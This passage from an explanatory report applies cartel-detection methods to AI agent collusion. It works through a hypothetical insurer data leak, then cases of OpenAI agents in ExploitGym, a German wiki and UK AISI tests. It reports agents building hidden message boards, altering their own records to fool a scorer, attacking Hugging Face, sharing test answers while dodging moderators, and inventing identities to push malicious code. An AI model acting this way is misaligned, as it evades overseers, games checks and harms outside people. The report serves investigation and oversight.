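| An invented reason | Fairly well, if the agent gives staff one reason and its partner another |
| A sudden change in behaviour | Fairly well, if nobody changed a prompt, model or tool that day |

The second factor needs the most care. For an agent, the nearest equivalent of giving up profit is doing its own job worse to help another agent, as when some OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face case risked their own tasks. But agents also neglect their tasks by mistake, and the coding agents that Choudhury and colleagues studied often broke procedure as a favour.

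In the insurer case, motive is weaker evidence than it may seem. The scoring rule rewarded every table that reached the partner site, so B's and C's scores would have risen on the night of the leak even if the leak had been an accident. The rule becomes stronger evidence if the agents stop dropping labels once the investigator guarantees them a full score.

Unlike competition authorities, investigators of agents can rerun an agent to measure how often it behaves suspiciously without colluding. Kovacic and colleagues warn that nobody can tell how strongly a factor indicates collusion from a list of convicted cartels, because the list doesn't show how often innocent firms behave the same way. It also omits every cartel that escaped detection. The insurer can run 500 fresh copies of B that have never had contact with C and count how many drop the label. If 100 do, B's behaviour is weak evidence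 of collusion. If none do, the true rate for such copies is probably below 1%, and the behaviour could be strong evidence, provided the copies faced the same files and instructions as B.

There is no equally good way to find out how often colluding agents would drop the label, so the ratio between their rate and that of uninvolved copies remains uncertain. But a behaviour that uninvolved copies often show cannot be strong evidence of collusion. If 20% of uninvolved copies drop the label, colluding agents can be at most five times as likely to drop it, because they cannot do so more than 100% of the time.

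### Choosing a response

A company doesn't need the same certainty for everything it might do. Kovacic and colleagues derive the required probability from the harm of each possible mistake. Let p be the probability that the agents colluded, h₁ the harm of acting when they didn't, and h₂ the harm of failing to act when they did. Acting has the lower expected harm when

$$(1-p)\,h_1 < p\,h_2,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{h_1}{h_1+h_2}$$

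A 90% threshold, a rough figure for criminal cases, implies that convicting an innocent firm is nine times as harmful as letting a guilty one go. A threshold of about 50%, as in ordinary civil cases, implies that the two mistakes are equally harmful.

The insurer might use these invented figures:

| Response | What must be likely enough | h₁ | h₂ | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
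| Pause the harmful step | The harm will happen again | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Inquire | The agents colluded | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Redesign the workflow to withstand collusion | The agents colluded | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Attribute the harm to collusion | The agents colluded | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The insurer should take the page down and stop C's uploads at once, even if it still thinks collusion is very unlikely, because the sequence will repeat whatever its cause. If the product manager designed it, it will run again tonight. If three unconnected rules produced it, they will do so again as soon as A collects more customer files. If the agents are colluding, they will continue for as long as their arrangement works.

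If C also posts emergency contact details that brokers need, the insurer can limit the pause to tables that contain customer data. Before shutting any agent down, staff should copy its memory, prompts and recent context, since restarting it may erase information needed to replay its actions. They should also watch other ways data could leave the company, because blocking C's uploads doesn't stop A from sending email.

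In the worked calculation, the undeclared step alone raises the probability of collusion to 7%, which justifies an inquiry. American courts similarly let plaintiffs search the defendants' records on the basis of a plausible complaint, but require stronger evidence for them to win. The insurer should start with quick inquiries that could change its next decision. Asking the product manager for an approval dated before the leak takes five minutes and could make hundreds of replays unnecessary.

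With all three findings, the probability is 70%, which justifies a redesign. Adding a column for labels would work only if the leak is accidental, because colluding agents could leave the column empty. A separate program that checks every table for customer names, and that no agent can edit, would stop the leak in either case. It would also stop the manager's workflow unless someone with authority granted an exception. The insurer could also change the scoring rule so that agents no longer gain by getting more tables past the filter.

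Redesigning the workflow doesn't require anyone to accept blame. RealPage agreed to change its software without admitting wrongdoing, and Kovacic and colleagues suggest that courts could accept weaker evidence when a public authority asks only for a change in future conduct. The insurer can likewise ask for a redesign on weaker evidence and without an admission of fault, as long as it doesn't later treat the redesign as proof that the agents colluded.

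Attribution needs the most evidence because others will act on it. The insurer might withdraw a model from service, the model's developer might retrain it, and a regulator might decide that no employee was at fault. If the product manager had ordered the leak, a finding of collusion would protect her and leave the real cause in place. Wrongly blaming an employee for the agents' collusion could get that person fired while the agents kept colluding in another department.

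At 70%, the insurer should not announce that its agents colluded. It can report what it has established, for example that removing a message stopped the harmful step and that company rules forbade publishing the data, and add that the agents probably shared an aim but that this is unproven. To get from 70% to 90%, it would need one more independent finding about four times as probable under collusion as under the other explanations combined. B's nightly report might provide that finding if B told staff, on the nights when it dropped labels, that all labels were intact, and if the report template was working properly.

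## A real case: the OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could break into software. One was the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an internal research model. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. About 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face.

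Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and an account from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote the METR account. They could read both the agents' messages and the agents' written reasoning, but most investigators won't have access to both.

### From an unsolvable task to an attack

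The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to reach a secret string, the flag, and submit it as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible.

On 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 decided that its task was one of these. It had noticed that other agents were using the same internal service for downloading software, and it left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised board.

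They soon worked out how to produce flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, which led them to believe that a scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. Most of the work on the board then went into fooling the scorer. Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold information about how the scorer worked, and on 11 July hundreds of them joined an attack on the company. They got past several restrictions, ran their own commands on its servers and copied private data, including four code repositories.

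As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up a scorer that read transcripts. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running, and METR could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

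### Had anyone authorised it?

Under the declared workflow, each agent was to work alone on one task and use only the weakness it had been given. The instructions said that any other approach would fail. Every message on the board departed from this workflow, so the deviation was clear without calculating a fitness score.

The agents also knew that the attack was not part of their job. METR had AI classifiers search between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs of this. Agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and METR found none that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent decided that the activity was malicious and did not take part.

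However, OpenAI's staff had already come across an earlier message board. On 27 June, they traced unusual network activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were leaving each other messages in the same service. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test, and the board remained until OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time that the board existed or understand why it mattered.

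Hugging Face had not consented to the attack, and no one at OpenAI could have consented on its behalf. Someone could reasonably argue that OpenAI had tolerated the agents' messages, but that would defend only their use of the board.

Some of the earlier events look more like accidents. On 4 July, the agents made so many requests that the software service broke down, and neither report suggests that any agent wanted this. The impossible tasks were also an accident. But the attack on Hugging Face was not, since the agents involved wrote down what they hoped to find there and divided up the work of getting it.

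### What the shared model and the impossible tasks explain

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model, and copies of one model tend to behave alike. They also tended to be stuck on the same kind of problem. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task therefore came up about 47 times as often as a task that some model had solved:

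$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47$$

Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board.

These common causes explain why so many agents looked for a way to cheat, and may partly explain why they targeted Hugging Face. In May, during an unrelated training exercise, an agent that could not find a file it needed searched for it on Hugging Face because it guessed that the exercise had come from there. Similarly, PHASEONE10841 started its message board without knowing that other agents in the same tests had started a smaller one about five hours earlier.

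But common causes don't explain which agents took part, or when. Tens of thousands of agents ran on the same two models, and at most about one in twenty used the board. If OpenAI spread its runs evenly over the tasks, at least 4,000 agents had an unsolved task, and most of them never used the board.

The timing is stronger evidence. Early on 11 July, an agent posted a method for getting data out of Hugging Face, and another agent confirmed that it worked. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%. OpenAI had launched these agents in several batches over several days, so they had not all just reached the same stage of their work.

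A control group of agents that had not used the board would show how much difference it made. METR found its main set of transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, so it could not say how many of the others, with the same model and equally hopeless tasks, tried to attack Hugging Face on their own. If many did, the board mattered less than it seems. If almost none did, and the two groups had similar amounts of time, that would be strong evidence that the board led agents to act on a common temptation to attack.

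### A mailbox invented twice

As the board filled up, agents had trouble finding messages meant for them. Some began to create personal mailboxes, and METR traced how the practice began:

| Time | Event | What the transcripts suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, 21:13 | An agent creates a mailbox and announces it on the board. Nobody uses it | Invention |
| About 5 hours later | Another agent creates one, reasoning that this would be a new convention | Probably a separate invention |
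| About 8 hours after that | A further agent creates one | Unclear |
| 7 minutes after that | An agent inspects the newest mailbox and makes its own in the same way | Copying |

Both inventors complained that the main list of messages had grown too long, and they probably ran on the same model, so it isn't surprising that they came up with the same solution. METR believes that the second agent did not get the idea from the first, but this isn't certain, because the first mailbox had been announced publicly and the second agent could have seen the announcement without mentioning it.

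The copying is easier to establish, because the agent had looked at another agent's mailbox and wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the new convention. Its own mailbox eventually collected 124 entries.

The transcripts record what each agent had read before it acted, so they show that both copying and the shared model led to the four mailboxes. An investigator with only the board's log would see them all appear in about 13 hours and might conclude that one idea had spread from agent to agent. Attributing all four to the shared model would miss the copying.

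The agents' attempts to alter their own records followed a similar course. At least three agents seem to have succeeded independently, without others adopting their methods. Another agent then shared an easily reusable method, and by the end of 9 July at least 30 agents had altered something in their records. METR isn't sure why the earlier methods didn't spread, but they may have been harder to find and use.

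### Replies, assignments and sacrifices

By a strict count, nearly 25,000 of the messages were replies that named a sender or a recipient. Agents asked each other for files, offered to check each other's work and apologised for false alarms. They developed rules for shared equipment, such as announcing a "hold" when nobody else should touch something. After one agent posted under another's name by mistake, 19 agents began signing their messages so that others could verify who had written them.

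One agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name, did much of the organising. It arrived about ten hours after the board began, with the same task as PHASEONE10841 but far more time left, and PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes. PHASEONE[big] gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others.

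METR picked 30 agents' runs at random and found that 9 had received work that came from PHASEONE[big], directly or through other agents. With a sample this small, the true share could be between about 17% and 48%. Even the lower figure would mean that one agent's plans had reached around 200 others.

Sometimes the transcripts show a message changing what an agent did. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board whether anyone objected. Another agent vetoed the idea, saying it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it. The first agent already had doubts, so it might have dropped the idea anyway, and only a replay without the veto could show whether it would have.

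Agents risked their own tasks for the group, which is the most striking evidence of a common aim. Some ran experiments on the scorer even though the results would reach the board only after their own runs had ended. Others tried things that could disable the program they were supposed to break into. PHASEONE[big] had certain agents recruit volunteers with little time left. When one volunteer tried to postpone its experiment, another agent pressed it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of others. "We should obey collective," the volunteer wrote. Its reasoning suggests that it went ahead, though METR could not confirm this.

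In cartel cases, acting against one's own interest is a plus factor. Here the sacrifices were often smaller than they look. Agents believed that once a flag they had obtained by cheating appeared in their transcript, the scorer would fail them whatever they did next. Many of the volunteers were in this position. One agent with a lot of time left decided to give up its run because it thought its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agents still cared about their own results. The one that first suggested the experiments on the scorer removed its own experiment shortly before submitting, because it thought the risk to its task was too high.

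The agents helped each other even when they had nothing to gain, which is better evidence of a common aim. They regularly posted discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and METR did not notice agents leaving the general work to others while they concentrated on their own problems.

METR also had an AI model list the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

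| Reason | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Curiosity about what they might find | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An agent could have had most of these reasons on its own. That doesn't count against collusion, since the members of a cartel also want profits for themselves. A way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task, so an agent that joined the attack could serve both itself and the group. The aim counts as shared because agents split up the search and passed on what they found.

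The agents coordinated towards an end that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face wanted, so as a group they colluded. But some of the 700 may have tried a method from the board once and gone back to other work, and the number of participants doesn't separate them from the agents that organised the attack.

### Did training teach the agents to go along?

An important open question is whether the agents joined in so readily because of their training. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that they had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some situations, so they may have taken requests on the board for legitimate instructions. Investigating this was outside METR's agreed scope.

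OpenAI's report supports part of this explanation. It says that OpenAI trained the internal model to be persistent and good at working with other agents. In training, OpenAI gives its models an official tool for exchanging messages. But when its researchers reviewed the records, they found that agents had occasionally improvised their own channels, even without the tool, and that training had rewarded this. During one of the training runs behind the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

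This makes it likely that training gave the agents the idea of using a message board, but it doesn't show that they attacked Hugging Face because other agents told them to. Only 25 of the 100 agents above mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, although a habit of going along with others could also affect agents that gave other reasons.

When Rose and colleagues gave other models the chance to answer a request for help on a shared board, hardly any did. The comparison is rough because their models and tasks were different, but the result fits the idea that the internal model was unusually willing to cooperate.

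A replay could test the explanation directly. An investigator could show the board to a copy of the internal model and change who seems to have written the messages, or compare the copy's behavior with that of a version from before the collaboration training. METR could not do this because it had no access to the model, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either.

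The closest thing to such a test is an evaluation OpenAI built after the incident, which measures how often models break into infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when a model had the software and standing instructions OpenAI uses in its products instead of the sparse instructions used for testing. This suggests that clearer rules would have prevented much of the harm. The result provides little evidence about deference to other agents, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not measure how the models responded to messages.

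If trained deference turns out to be the cause, the agents would still have coordinated towards an unwanted end. But the main remedy would then be for OpenAI to change how it trains its models, and other models trained that way might do the same in a test where every task can be solved.

### How far to trust the investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and their conclusions changed as they received more data. On the first two visits they had up to about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To check how complete this set was, they randomly sampled messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They found the writers of only 3 of the 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

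OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR already had some of them. This time METR matched 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set, although for 6 of the 99 it could not find the action that produced the message. METR concludes that the agents in its set wrote well over 95% of the messages. A sample of 100 is slightly too small to support that, since 99 matches are also compatible with a true figure just under 95%, but the set was clearly close to complete.

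With the smaller set, METR was unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. It needed the larger set to follow the big joint projects from start to finish and to learn that agents had altered some of their records. Any investigator can use the same check by picking messages at random and seeing whether the transcripts account for them.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so no one could have read all the material in six days. METR gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. One agent overlooked a large part of the data for a graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

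Some of the possible errors bear directly on collusion. METR found that its analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described an agent's misleading note to Hugging Face without making clear that it was deceptive. METR worries that the analysis may excuse the agents' deceptions and exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. METR did not catch it lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

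These problems affect some findings more than others. Messages that the investigators read and quoted clearly show that agents gave each other assignments and volunteered for experiments. The count of replies came from simple text searches. The table of 100 agents' reasons depends almost entirely on an AI model's judgment, which METR did not have time to check carefully. A different method might well change the figures for curiosity or for helping others, but it is unlikely to reduce interest in the scorer from 97 of the 100 agents to a minority.

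The altered records are a further difficulty. METR found clear evidence of them in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, and the agents usually described in their reasoning what they were doing. More skilful alterations would have been harder to notice. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both findings can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received, and neither report says whether they do.

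The agents' motive for altering records is better documented. In every case METR saw, they wanted to fool the automated scorer, and they rarely wrote about hiding anything from people. But they believed the scorer was there to enforce OpenAI's rules, so they were still trying to get around what they thought was OpenAI's check. None of them tried to alert a person to the attack, and only three to six considered it.

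OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the dates, agreed on the questions in advance, could redact confidential information and let METR quote only thirty passages of the agents' original reasoning. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise in its report. The agreed period ended on 13 July, but agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

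### The wiki, where only the messages survived

In September 2026, Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers described the German wiki that agents had used to pass answers to one another. They had no help from the company whose models were involved. After the Hugging Face attack, they began looking for traces of AI agents on the internet and asked an AI model to suggest the kinds of site where agents might be able to leave messages.

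Agents made more than 15,000 edits, according to Fortune (2026). *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that the agents posted under 3,700 self-given names over six weeks, and that their posts included test answers, ways around restrictions and suggestions for impersonating the site's moderators.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives a timeline. The first link collections appeared on 24 May, and a moderator removed them as spam on 2 June. From 16 June, agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June, they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. They began making backup copies, and one posted a notice telling others where to look if a page disappeared.

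This is strong evidence of coordination, even without access to the agents' reasoning. The moderator had unintentionally run the test of blocking one route and seeing whether agents find another. A notice directing other agents to a copy makes sense only if its writer expects them to look for it, whereas a shared habit might explain why many agents save copies of their own work. The messages also suggest a motive, since the agents' tasks seem to have had a time limit and ready-made answers would save time.

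However, posts alone leave open questions that transcripts could answer. The researchers acknowledged that they did not fully know what the agents had done. An answer on the wiki shows that one agent offered help, but not that another agent used it. The 3,700 names also may not correspond to 3,700 agents. METR had the same doubt about the names on the Hugging Face board, and resolved it only when it could match messages to transcripts.

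It is also unclear how so many agents ended up on the same obscure site. Willison suggests that training may have taught them where to go, which would make the wiki itself a common cause. Or each agent may have searched for a suitable site and found messages already there. Records of the first edits each agent read would help decide between these explanations, but only the company that ran the agents would have them.

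The researchers could not tell from the posts alone whose agents these were or what rules they had been given. The agents described themselves as OpenAI's, and Reuters, which Willison quotes, reported that people familiar with the matter said the same. Whether the agents were forbidden to share answers depends on instructions that nobody outside the company has seen. They discussed how to escape restrictions, which suggests they knew they were breaking some rule, though perhaps not one against sharing answers.

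The researchers may have found only part of the activity. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding more sites after the story broke. METR could estimate what it was missing by tracing random messages to transcripts, but someone searching the open internet has no complete list to sample from.

### The UK tests, where investigators had every run

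The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in late July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to try to persuade a software project's maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

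Single agents did most of this, but some of it crossed from one run to another. One agent posted public messages inviting others working on the same exercise to collaborate, and included instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* adds that agents in separate runs came to share one account and used it to host a message board.

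The later agents used what they found, which shows that the earlier agents influenced them. A shared aim is harder to prove, because an agent can use a tool without caring about the agent that left it. The invitation shows that its writer wanted a partner, and the message board suggests that others did too. But the published accounts include much less of what the agents wrote to each other than METR's account does.

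AISI had the transcripts of all 122 runs, including the 112 in which nothing went wrong, so it could make a comparison that METR could not. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could solve the exercise only by going beyond its limits. Some agents with correct instructions also misbehaved, so AISI concludes that the mistake contributed to the behaviour but does not fully explain it.

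It is less clear than in the Hugging Face case whether the agents were disobeying anyone. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't thought such a warning necessary. AISI also can't be sure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people rather than part of the exercise. An agent that thinks a maintainer is fictional may still be coordinating with other agents, but it isn't knowingly deceiving a real person.

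The evidence available in each case determined what investigators could conclude:

| | Hugging Face | German wiki | UK tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Nearly all of those on the main board | Public edits that the researchers found | Those in the transcripts and on public sites |
| Written reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them from agents that used the board | None | Transcripts of all 122 runs |
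| Agents that did not take part in the communication | Hardly any | None | Yes |
| Well supported | Influence, division of labour and a shared aim | Exchange of answers, and efforts to keep the channel open | Influence between runs, and how often agents broke out of the exercise |
| Unresolved | Whether training made agents defer to others, and what similar agents did without the board | Whose rules applied, how agents found the site and what they did with the answers | How far agents shared an aim, and whether they knew that the people were real |

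AISI is also in the best position to run the missing experiment. With the developers' help, it could repeat the exercise with and without the first agent's invitation, and count how often later agents look for partners in each case.
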